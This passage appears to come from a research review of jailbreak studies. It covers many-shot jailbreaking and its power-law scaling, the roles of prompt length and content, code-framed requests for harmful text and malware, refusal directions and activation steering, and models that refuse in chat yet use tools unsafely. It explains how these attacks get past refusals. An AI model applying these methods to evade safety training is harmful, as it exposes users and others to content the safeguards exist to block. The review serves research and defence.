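The rates were still rising at 205 demonstrations, when the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Most responses in the first column were still not harmful at that point, so "consistently" overstates that result. The word fits the other two test sets better. All five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt held about 128 demonstrations, and Claude 2.0 insulted users more than 90% of the time at 256. But the insult rate had already passed 50% at about eight demonstrations, so five probably had some effect there.

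The number of examples needed varies widely. Wei, Wang and colleagues reported 79% success against GPT-4 with only fifteen demonstrations, while the same number had little effect on Claude 2.0. They used a different set of requests, so differences between the models may not explain the whole gap.

The demonstrations did not have to match the topic of the final request, as long as they were varied. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. In most of the other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the effect, but adding demonstrations still strengthened it. This fits the idea that examples are evidence about what kind of assistant is answering. Answered questions on a single topic might come from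 an assistant that makes an exception for that topic, whereas answered questions on several topics suggest one that will answer anything.

Part of the team repeated the experiment on HarmBench with separately written code. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in that benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

### The power law

Success rates reveal little while they are close to zero. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful responses, which can fall steadily even while the model refuses every time. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

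$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $C$ sets the height of the curve, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples are added. $K$ is the floor that the NLL approaches as $n$ grows. If $K$ is zero, $C$ is the NLL after one demonstration, and $\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$, so the measurements fall on a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ when both axes are logarithmic.

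Take the invented values $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. Then

$$\text{NLL}(4) = \frac{10}{2} = 5, \qquad \text{NLL}(64) = \frac{10}{8} = 1.25, \qquad \text{NLL}(256) = \frac{10}{16} = 0.625.$$

Halving the NLL always takes four times as many demonstrations. If extra safety training doubles $C$ to 20, getting down to 1.25 takes 256 demonstrations instead of 64. In general, doubling $C$ multiplies the number needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is four in this case, so an attacker can offset the extra training with a context window four times as long.

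Changes to the other two constants are harder to overcome by adding demonstrations. With $C$ back at 10 and $\alpha$ cut to 0.25, an NLL of 1.25 would take 4,096 demonstrations. With $K = 2$, no number would be enough. This matters for defences because, in Anthropic's experiments, safety training mostly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ unchanged.

Converting these values into probabilities gives approximate success rates when the response is a single word such as "Yes". An NLL of 1.25, for example, corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1.25}$, or 29%. For longer responses, the conversion gives a rate that is far too low, because the NLL refers to one exact text and a model can comply in many other words. For the harmful requests in the table above, the NLL of the whole reference answer stayed between roughly 400 and 560 as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 64. Even an NLL of 400 corresponds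 to a probability of about $10^{-174}$, yet at 64 demonstrations Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to between 14% and 37% of the requests.

Averaging the NLL across requests can also understate the average probability of a harmful response. If a model gives the harmful response a probability of 0.9 for one request and 0.001 for another, the average probability is 45%, but converting the average NLL back into a probability gives 3%. The law therefore describes how much likelier a given text becomes. Researchers have to measure how often an attack succeeds at a given NLL separately for each kind of test.

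The same figures show that real exponents can be far smaller than 0.5. A fall from 560 to 400 is a factor of only 1.4 over a 64-fold increase in demonstrations, so $\alpha$ is below 0.1 if $K$ is zero. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, raising $C$ by a tenth would multiply the number of demonstrations needed by 2.6.

### What shifts the curve

On the insults test, Anthropic tried three ways of relabelling the speakers in the demonstrations. The new labels moved the line up or down but hardly changed its slope, and if anything they made the attack more effective. The team suggests that safety training may not have covered the unfamiliar labels, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. In a related experiment, the team replaced the two speakers' labels in ordinary conversations with "banana" and "orange". Within a few exchanges, the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble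 those of the usual labels, so a model evidently learns the layout of a conversation from the prompt as well as its content.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given NLL. Anthropic took this as a warning that the problem could grow with scale, but the pattern may not be general. For an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent at every size, where only the floor depended on size, fit the results well on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, two harmless question sets. The same formula did not work for the psychopathy questions.

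The power law also held when the team tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six harmless question sets, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. Anthropic took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the weakness might also damage a model's ability to learn a translation style or a file format from examples.

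The inference is reasonable but not strong, because many different processes produce power laws. The team derived one from a simplified model in which a single attention head averages information from all the examples, and the result approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/n$. Under that power law ($\alpha = 1$), 98% of the total improvement after the first example has happened by the 64th, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful response rate that roughly doubled or tripled between 64 and 205 demonstrations. Anthropic offered the derivation as an illustration and left the testing to others.

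### Why simple Bayesian updating gives a different curve

The two-hypothesis cake example does not produce a power law. Suppose one assistant always answers cake requests and the other never does, so the probability of a recipe equals the probability of the first hypothesis. With the earlier prior of 0.001 and a likelihood ratio of three per demonstration, the NLL of answering compares with the invented power law as follows.

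| Demonstrations | Power law | Two-hypothesis update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.00002 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

At first, each demonstration lowers the Bayesian NLL by a fixed amount, about 1.1. Soon after the first hypothesis becomes the more likely one, each demonstration divides the NLL by about three. On logarithmic axes, the NLL therefore curves downwards ever more steeply, but Anthropic's measurements do not follow this curve.

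One fix is to give later examples less weight, as Bigelow and colleagues do with their discount. If the total evidence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the odds grow as a power of $n$, and the NLL ends up following a power law exactly. Dai and Patel's regression has this form because it uses the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues' discount is milder, so their curve eventually falls faster than any power law, although the difference could be hard to detect within 128 examples.

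Arora and colleagues keep the Bayesian update but loosen two of its assumptions. Their law for the probability of the next example is

$$P(n) = \frac{\rho_+\,p_+^{\,\kappa n + 1} + \rho_-\,p_-^{\,\kappa n + 1}}{\rho_+\,p_+^{\,\kappa n} + \rho_-\,p_-^{\,\kappa n}}.$$

The two values of $\rho$ are the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and the two values of $p$ are the probabilities that each hypothesis assigns to an example of the behaviour. The new constant $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the model learns, so $\kappa = 0.1$ means that ten examples count as one. Because $p_+$ can be less than one, the NLL levels off at $-\log p_+$ instead of falling towards zero. This limit corresponds to $K$ in the power law.

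Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with the alternatives on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve, and most of the differences between laws were not statistically significant. They scored the fits on probabilities rather than on NLL. Once a probability has passed 99%, two laws can agree almost perfectly on that scale while their NLLs differ by many powers of ten. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the laws on the part of the curve where simple Bayesian updating and the power law disagree most.

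Averaging over requests could also reconcile the two. Suppose that the NLL for each request falls exponentially, as in the later part of the Bayesian curve, but at its own rate. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for positive quantities, then the average over all requests is exactly

$$C\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $n_c$ is a constant. With a floor added, this is the "bounded" power law that Anthropic found more accurate when the number of demonstrations is small. It also gives a finite value with no demonstrations at all, which the plain law does not. The match is only a mathematical possibility, but it means that a power law in the average does not rule out Bayesian updating on each request.

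### Length or content

A prompt with 256 demonstrations may weaken refusals because it is so long, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They filled the context windows of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of material, followed by one of 50 clearly harmful requests. On the Llama models especially, answered harmless questions raised the attack success rate at least as much as answered harmful ones. Ordinary prose, meaningless dummy text and a single repeated example also raised it.

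In their most direct test, Kim and colleagues used shorter or longer harmful examples to vary the number of examples while keeping the total length fixed. The success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens, whether 128, 512 or 2,048 examples filled the window. The curves typically rose to an early peak, fell, and rose again near the end of the window, rather than following a power law. Kim and colleagues also did not find the advantage for varied topics that Anthropic had reported. They suggest that the data may explain the difference, since they took their examples from public datasets, while Anthropic had a model write new ones.

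The prompts in the main comparisons also contained an instruction designed to get past refusals, which seriously complicates these experiments. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted, though they complied more often near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues therefore mainly measured how various kinds of filler interact with another jailbreak.

They also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where, as expected, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not. In the instruction-tuned version, harmless examples were more effective than harmful ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so long runs of harmful examples may have made the tuned model more likely to refuse. If so, the result would reflect a partly successful defence and would not show that models ignore what examples contain.

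Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, because their long texts contained neither demonstrations nor a jailbreak instruction. They combined each of 80 harmful HarmBench requests with harmless passages on a related topic, and also tried many-shot prompts for comparison. The figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | With many harmful demonstrations |
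|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Long harmless text can evidently weaken refusals even without examples to imitate. But the last two columns don't rise and fall together, as they should if demonstrations worked only by making the prompt long. On Gemini, demonstrations more than doubled the success rate, while harmless text added about five successes out of 80. On Qwen, harmless text helped and demonstrations had no effect. On Mistral, demonstrations made success much rarer. The two kinds of prompt may have differed in length, but that alone could hardly produce opposite results on different models.

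Two further results from Shah and colleagues count against length alone as the explanation. On Llama, text related to the request raised the success rate much more than irrelevant text of the same length. The position of the request also mattered, and on Llama attacks succeeded less often the later the request came. A many-shot prompt puts the request at the end, where harmless text was least effective on Llama.

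The best evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters comes from tests in which prompt length could not explain the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted a user who wanted a guitar, which neutral text of any length would not have caused, so it must have picked this up from the demonstrations. Anthropic's attempt with discrimination examples failed while a similar number of varied examples succeeded, which also suggests that content matters. Dai and Patel found further evidence in newer models, where the order of the demonstrations and the share that were harmful affected compliance even when the total number was fixed.

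Measurements of a model's internal activations also suggest that longer prompts weaken refusals. Researchers can often find a direction in these activations that corresponds to refusing, then measure how strongly a prompt activates it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), this signal weakened in Qwen3-14B as the harmless puzzle-solving text before a harmful request grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but it barely changed for harmless requests. Since the kind of text stayed the same, its length probably explains the weakening, at least in that model.

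Longer prompts do not always weaken refusals, however. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out as agents, using software tools, and padded the prompts with random tokens. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% (according to the paper's abstract) or about 40% (according to its results section). GPT-5 refused nearly always at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast also failed every harmless task at 200,000 tokens, so some of these changes probably reflect a general breakdown and have little to do with safety.

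*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that models declined innocent questions containing a false assumption more often as the prompt grew. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 15% of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Although these are not safety refusals, they show that a long context can make a model less likely to answer, as well as more likely.

A gap in training may explain why length has such erratic effects. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned some models on long safety examples and others on short safety examples mixed with long general-purpose ones. The models given short safety examples improved less on a test of safety in long contexts, even when those examples had the same questions and answers as the long ones with the surrounding text removed. Safe behaviour learned on short prompts apparently doesn't carry over fully to long ones, which is another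 case of mismatched generalisation. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it may not predict how the models would respond in conversation.

Length and content therefore both seem to matter. Longer prompts make some models refuse more and others less, and demonstrations also give the model something specific to continue. Kim and colleagues are right that harmful examples aren't always necessary, but their claim that length is the primary factor holds at most for the models and prompts they tested.

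### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have refitted Anthropic's power law to the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that the fit requires the probabilities a model assigns to chosen texts, which companies do not always provide. Anthropic had to leave Google's models out of the original study for that reason.

The existing replications used smaller open models, mostly from 2024. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 demonstrations, for both insults and answers to harmful questions. Panickssery also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments also reproduced the many-shot effect in the same Llama model.

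*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers the closest thing to a newer scaling law, for models that accept images as well as text. It replaces the power law with a logistic curve whose inputs include the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of all demonstrations and the number of distinct harmful categories among them. When fitted to some of the measurements, the curve accurately predicted success rates for combinations left out of the fit. The inclusion of share and variety suggests that the content of the demonstrations still matters in these models.

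The old exponents may not carry over to newer models. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 examples on harmless prediction tasks improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only about 4.7% and o3-mini's by about 1.8%, and o3-mini became less accurate between 64 and 512. These figures suggest that some newer models gain little from very long runs of examples, at least on tasks of this kind. They don't contradict the power law, because accuracy can stay flat while the NLL keeps falling.

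## Why a request framed as code can meet fewer refusals

Demonstrations give a model a pattern of answers to continue, but a code-completion prompt needs no earlier answers because the model can continue the unfinished program. Researchers use the term "code completion" for three different situations, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the others.

### Three kinds of request

Sometimes the user wants a program that does something the model's developer prohibits, such as malicious software. As an analogy, suppose a company has trained a coding assistant not to write cake-baking software, and a user asks for a program that makes an automatic oven bake a sponge cake. If the program works, running it produces a cake.

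In other cases the user wants prohibited text, and the program is only a wrapper for it. For example, the cookery assistant completes a half-written program with a sponge recipe in ordinary English. The finished program might print the recipe or do nothing, but it doesn't carry out the steps.

*Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) draws on a theory that helps separate these cases. Code has an algorithmic channel, which the machine executes, and a natural-language channel of names and comments, which people read. The oven program breaks the rule in the algorithmic channel, while the recipe breaks it in the natural-language channel. A test of one channel can miss a violation in the other. For example, Tan and colleagues gave models ordinary programming problems plus an instruction to rename a variable to an offensive word. The resulting code can pass every functional test because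 the name doesn't affect what the program does.

In the third situation, a programmer types the first lines of a file, and a completion tool in the editor suggests the next ones. There is no conversation, so nobody has asked a question and there is no assistant's turn in which to decline. If the file starts with the steps for a sponge cake, the tool may suggest the next step.

*CodeAttack* (Ren and colleagues) and *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) mainly tested prohibited text inside code. Both took requests from AdvBench, many of which ask for harmful guidance rather than software. *CodeMimicry* reports that 97% of the programs obtained ran without errors. This is little evidence that the harmful content was accurate, since a program that prints a sponge recipe runs equally well whether or not the recipe works.

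### Three explanations

The coverage explanation applies mismatched generalisation to code. It has three premises:

1. Pretraining includes so much source code that the model can understand a request expressed in it.
2. Safety training consists mostly of conversations in natural language.
3. From those conversations, the model learned to refuse requests that resemble them, and not every request with the same meaning.

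If all three premises hold, the cookery assistant understands the half-written program but has never learned to decline it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the third premise as overfitting, because safety training uses limited data and the model learns the particular patterns in that data too closely. The second premise is weaker than it used to be. *PurpCode* (2025) describes safety training built for coding models. This training first teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks.

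According to the completion explanation, finishing the code becomes the model's task. Developers train models to finish programs, and an apology is a very unlikely next line in a source file. The explanation also assumes that this tendency to finish the code can outweigh the training to refuse, which makes it a case of competing objectives. Unlike the coverage explanation, it doesn't require the model to overlook anything. The model might recognize that the recipe is prohibited and still write it because the program is incomplete without it.

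The intent explanation assumes that refusals depend on cues, such as suspicious words or a stated bad purpose. OpenAI's o3 behaved this way when a slight change of wording decided whether it answered a technical question. The explanation also assumes that code often lacks such cues, because a function's description usually covers what it does and not why anyone wants it, and that models tend to answer when the cues are unclear. This fits the oven program better than the recipe. Software that heats an oven on a timer is useful for bread as well as cake, so answering may even be the right decision, whereas the company's policy prohibits the sponge recipe whatever the reader intends.

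All three explanations can be true together, but they predict different results when a researcher changes one thing about the prompt or the training.

| Change | Coverage | Completion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the request further from plain English | More answers, as long as the model can still read it | Little change | More answers, if the change hides suspicious words |
| Remove the instructions to complete the code | Little change | Fewer answers | Little change |
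| Put suspicious words back | Little change | Little change | Fewer answers |
| Add code to the safety training data | Far fewer answers | Somewhat fewer | Depends on the cues in the new data |

### The CodeAttack results of 2024

Ren and colleagues tested eight models of the time on the 520 AdvBench requests, using three versions of their prompt ranked by similarity to natural language. GPT-4 judged the responses, and its judgments matched those of a majority of human raters 95% of the time. The table shows attack success rates.

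| Model | Closest to English | Intermediate | Furthest from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The paper's best-known claim, that the method got past every model's safeguards more than 80% of the time, is roughly true only if one picks the best version for each model after seeing the results. No single version reached 80% on all eight models.

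Ren and colleagues read the rising averages as evidence that safety training generalises less well as the input moves away from natural language. But between the intermediate version and the one furthest from English, success fell on five of the eight models. The average rose only because the two GPT-4 models and Claude-2 each jumped by about 50 points. Ren and colleagues attribute the falls to the weaker models often misunderstanding the task in the furthest version. This is consistent with the coverage explanation, which predicts more answers only while the model can still understand the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar trouble with Base64.

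The trend is less decisive than it looks. The ranking by distance from English is based on intuition rather than measurement. The intent explanation also predicts the same trend, because harmful meaning is harder to spot in a request that looks less like English.

The team also varied the programming language, using 50 of the requests. Success against Claude-2 was 24% with Python, 72% with C++ and 74% with Go. Ren and colleagues attribute such gaps to the scarcity of some languages in training data. That could explain the result for Go, but they list C++ among the popular languages, and its success rate was nearly as high. Liang and colleagues later found no real difference between Python, Julia, Go and Java on Llama-3.3-70B, but success was at least 96% with all four, which left little room for a difference.

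Ren and colleagues ran a small test of the completion explanation. They reasoned that if models are biased towards finishing code, adding more code to the prompt should strengthen the effect, even if the extra code is harmless. When they added an unrelated sorting program, the success rate rose from 32% to 42% on the November GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2, or five and nine more successes out of 50 requests. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither is large enough to rule out chance if one treats the two sets of responses as independent.

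In the control condition, the same sorting program accompanied a harmful request in plain English, and both models still refused every time. Including code in the prompt therefore did not weaken their refusals unless the request itself was part of the code.

CodeLlama-70B, which Meta made by training Llama-2-70B further on code, was much more vulnerable than Llama-2-70B to the version closest to English (93% versus 40%). The extra training on code may have made the model more likely to complete any code it is given. But further training of any kind can weaken refusals, and the two models were almost equally vulnerable to the intermediate version.

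### Code without the surrounding instructions

Liang and colleagues tested whether code alone is responsible for the fewer refusals by changing only the text that accompanied the code in 50 AdvBench requests to GPT-4o. If code alone were responsible, changing that text would make little difference.

| What accompanied the code | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 90% |
| The same instructions in other words | 72% |
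| A one-line request to complete the code | 40% |
| Nothing | 36% |
| Full instructions without the wording against refusing | 32% |

The last three rows represent 20, 18 and 16 successes, so they are effectively the same. Nearly all of the benefit of the full instructions disappeared when the researchers removed the wording that discouraged refusals. That wording is ordinary English and can work without any code. Wei and colleagues had found in 2023 that instructions ruling out the usual forms of refusal could make GPT-4 answer harmful requests written in plain English. When they reversed the instructions, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers.

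More than half of the 90% therefore seems to come from a familiar trick used alongside the code. Without that trick, the rate was 36%. With 50 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, but GPT-4 models usually refuse AdvBench requests when a user simply asks, so code on its own probably weakens refusals. The rate for a single attempt may be lower, because in the main experiment, which also gave 90% for GPT-4o, the attack could revise its prompt after a failure and try up to five times.

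The bare-code result is also hard to explain by completion. A one-line request to complete the program should have made the task clearer, yet it added only two successes. Perhaps an unfinished program already makes the task obvious.

Even the bare code contained a lot of English, in its comments and in the descriptions of its functions. When Liang and colleagues removed this text, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 20%, and it fell by a similar amount on two Llama models. They conclude that comments are an important factor but not the only one. The models might have refused more often, or the code might no longer have made clear what the user wanted. The attack success rate counts both outcomes as failures, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

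On either reading, the request was largely in natural language. This is a problem for the simplest coverage explanation, which is that safety training covers English and the attack works by using something else. A better version would be that safety training covers English inside a program less well than English addressed to an assistant in conversation.

Few studies have tested the remedy directly. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 of their own attack prompts and 100 harmless code samples, and the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 90% to 62%. Filling the gap in coverage helped, but less than one would expect if the gap were the whole problem. A small fine-tuning run is a weak substitute for a developer's full safety training, so the explanation could still be right despite the remaining 62%.

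Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested four newer commercial models in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Harmful requests framed as a single code-fixing task succeeded in 8 of 816 cases, while the same requests within a longer coding project succeeded in all 816. Direct requests in chat also succeeded in 8 cases, so the simple code framing did not increase the number of successes. The presence of code alone therefore doesn't explain why refusals weakened in the longer project. The completion explanation fits well, because a project gives the model a goal that a refusal would leave unfinished. But the project also changed the number of turns and the apparent purpose of the work, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

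### Do suspicious words make the difference?

*SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the intent explanation more directly, using requests for malicious programs. The researchers wrote each of 104 tasks in plain English and as an engineering specification (a formal description of what programmers should build), both with and without openly suspicious words. Five small open models refused 74–100% of the plain requests that contained the words and 38–66% of those that didn't. The models refused only 0–9% of the specifications, even when the words were present.

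The intent explanation fits the results for plain requests but not for specifications. Removing a few words from a plain request made refusals much rarer, though many remained. Putting those words back into a specification hardly changed how often the models refused, so their absence can't be why the models answered the specifications.

A defender of the explanation could reply that a specification is also a cue, since it resembles legitimate professional work and so makes a suspicious word ambiguous. This amendment is reasonable, but it brings the explanation close to the other two. From outside the model, it is hard to tell whether the model complied because the request looked like ordinary engineering or because it looked like a task to finish.

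Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications also differed from the plain requests in length, in the role assigned to the model and in the output requested. The study is evidence about the form of a request more than about code completion, because the specifications weren't unfinished programs. A low refusal rate did not always mean useful code. Of Mistral's 104 responses to the specifications without suspicious words, 53 were broken or repetitive text.

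### What happens inside the model

Liang and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the difference between code prompts it refused and those it answered. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state of the last token in the prompt matters most here, because the model uses it to choose the first token of its response.

The team recorded these states for 50 attack prompts that the model refused, 50 that it answered, and 50 samples of harmless code. In two-dimensional plots, the three groups overlapped in the early layers. From about layer 16, halfway through the network, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the answered ones stayed mixed with the harmless code.

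To put a number on this, Liang and colleagues defined a refusal direction at each layer. If $\mu$ stands for the average hidden state of a group, the direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

A group's score, $\mu \cdot v$, measures how far its average $\mu$ lies along the direction $v$. Refused prompts scored high, harmless code scored low, and the answered prompts scored close to the harmless code at every layer. Liang and colleagues conclude that successful prompts keep the network out of the region of states that leads to refusal.

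Part of this result follows from the definition. The gap between the refused and harmless scores is

$$(\mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot v = \lVert \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert,$$

which is positive whenever the two averages differ at all. Even two random halves of the same data would show a gap. Only the position of the answered prompts could have come out differently. If the direction were pure noise, they should have landed about halfway between the other two groups. They landed near the harmless code, so the analysis did find something.

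The study's finding is less clear. The researchers sorted the attack prompts by whether the model refused them, then examined the state from which the model starts its response. At that point, the model is about to apologise if it is refusing, and about to write more code if it is answering an attack prompt or responding to harmless code. The clusters may partly reflect this difference in output, regardless of what the model has recognised about the request.

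The samples are also small and come from one model with eight billion parameters. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows the more usual method and uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests in plain English. Finding a direction that way and then applying it to code would have better tested whether ordinary refusal carries over to code, because the direction would not have depended on the refused code prompts.

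A model with a weak refusal signal may still have recognised the harm. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), researchers first found a single direction that controlled refusals, but later work found many such directions, and a separate one for harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also treats recognising harm and refusing as distinct behaviours. Liang and colleagues' measurements therefore don't establish their suggestion that Llama failed to distinguish the malicious intent of the code. The coverage and intent explanations predict such a failure, but under the completion explanation, the model could notice the harm and answer anyway.

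Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in their five models, one of which was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing suspicious words moved the plain requests closer to harmless ones, as Liang and colleagues' account would suggest. But the specifications were further from the harmless requests than the reworded plain requests were, even though the models refused the specifications less often. In Qwen3-8B, the distance from the harmless plain requests was 715 for the openly suspicious requests (100% refused), 447 for the reworded ones (38% refused) and 951 for the specifications (0% refused). A prompt evidently doesn't have to resemble a harmless one overall to get an answer. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

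The specifications did share a shift towards writing code. Chen and colleagues used harmless programming tasks to find a direction that separates prompts asking for code from prompts asking for an explanation or review, and the specifications moved towards the code side in all five models. On harmless tasks, an instruction to output only code moved prompts along this direction by 0.17 to 0.49, while changing the layout moved them by no more than 0.025. This fits the completion explanation, though Chen and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the shift causes the drop in refusals.

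To test whether the hidden states cause refusals, both teams changed them directly. When Liang and colleagues pushed the states of answered prompts towards those of refused ones, refusals rose, most strongly near layer 16. Pushing the other way made Llama answer prompts that it had refused. This is better evidence than the plots, but such experiments need careful controls. Chen and colleagues tried eight random directions on 58 prompts that Llama-3-8B had refused. Five changed no refusals, but the other three changed 1, 16 and 53. On Qwen3-8B, a strong enough push removed every refusal but also turned every output into broken text.

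In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in ordinary chat and then with tools available, such as one for placing trades. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe use of a tool. A weaker signal along the refusal direction predicted these failures fairly well in all five models. But restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated only 13–34% of the unsafe actions in four of the models. It eliminated 90% in the fifth, almost entirely because that model stopped using tools. If code prompts work similarly, a weaker refusal signal would help predict unsafe responses but would be only part of their cause.

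### Completion without a conversation

Code completion tools support the coverage explanation most clearly, because developers teach models to refuse mostly in replies, and a code suggestion isn't a reply. *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2024) found the commercial tools of the time extremely vulnerable, and suggests that safety training may work less well on other kinds of input because it focuses on natural language.

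The layout of a conversation also seems to matter in chat models. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) found that, after further training, Llama 2 Chat was generally safer when prompts used the usual chat markers than when they were plain text. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of 32 open models, found that recent models resisted misleading text fairly well when it came at the end of the user's message, but were far more vulnerable when the interface let a user write the start of the model's response. Li and colleagues warn that plain text-completion interfaces carry the same risk, since nothing in them separates the user's text from the model's.

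These were chat models, so the findings may not transfer to a tool that wasn't designed for conversation. It is also harder to tell what counts as a refusal in an editor. If a tool suggests nothing after the line "Cream the butter and sugar", it may have declined to help with a cake, or it may have had no good suggestion.

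## What benchmarks of malicious-code requests have found

Malicious software does the harm itself, just as the code in the earlier example makes an automatic oven bake a cake. Since 2023, researchers have released at least thirteen sets of requests for testing whether models refuse to write such software. A few also let researchers compare requests made in words with requests written as code.

### Descriptions and unfinished programs

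*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) made the clearest early comparison between text and code inputs. It tested eleven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several Llama models, on 473 requests. The models refused 40.36% of the 282 requests written as text, but only 11.52% of the 191 that supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. All eleven refused less often when the input was code.

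| Type of request | Requests | Average refusal rate | GPT-4's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that uses openly malicious words | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% |
| Text that only describes what the program does | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% |
| The same kind of description with a jailbreak added | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Malicious code to complete | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Malicious code to translate | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% |

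The first two rows suggest that the models relied heavily on vocabulary. They would tend to refuse a request for "cake-baking software" but often agree to write a program that heats a tin of batter to 180°C for 25 minutes. However, the two rows contain different requests, because Chen and colleagues sorted their prompts by whether each contained any of 83 keywords. *SpecCloak* is better evidence for the effect because it worded the same tasks both ways.

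Adding a jailbreak made six of the eleven models refuse more often. The jailbreak's wording came from a public collection written mostly for ChatGPT, and some developers may have trained their models to recognise it.

The text and code requests aren't matched either, so the gap between their refusal rates (40.36% and 11.52%) is hard to interpret. The text average includes requests with openly malicious words, which the models refused most. Comparing code completion with only the plain descriptions shrinks the gap from 29 percentage points to 13. The code prompts were also longer, up to 3,102 tokens compared with 1,048 for the text prompts.

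The amount of help requested also differed. In a text request, the user asks for a whole program. In the completion task, the user already has most of the program, and the missing part averaged 3.8 lines. In the translation task, the user already has the whole program. Filling in four lines of an existing oven program helps the user less than writing it from scratch, so a refusal prevents less.

The difference between completion and translation is also less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task itself affects how often models refuse. But 20 of the 100 completion prompts contained only the opening of a function and a description of its purpose, which makes them much more like text requests. If models refused about 48% of those 20 and treated the other 80 like the translation prompts, the 20 would account for the whole difference. The published averages combine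 the two groups.

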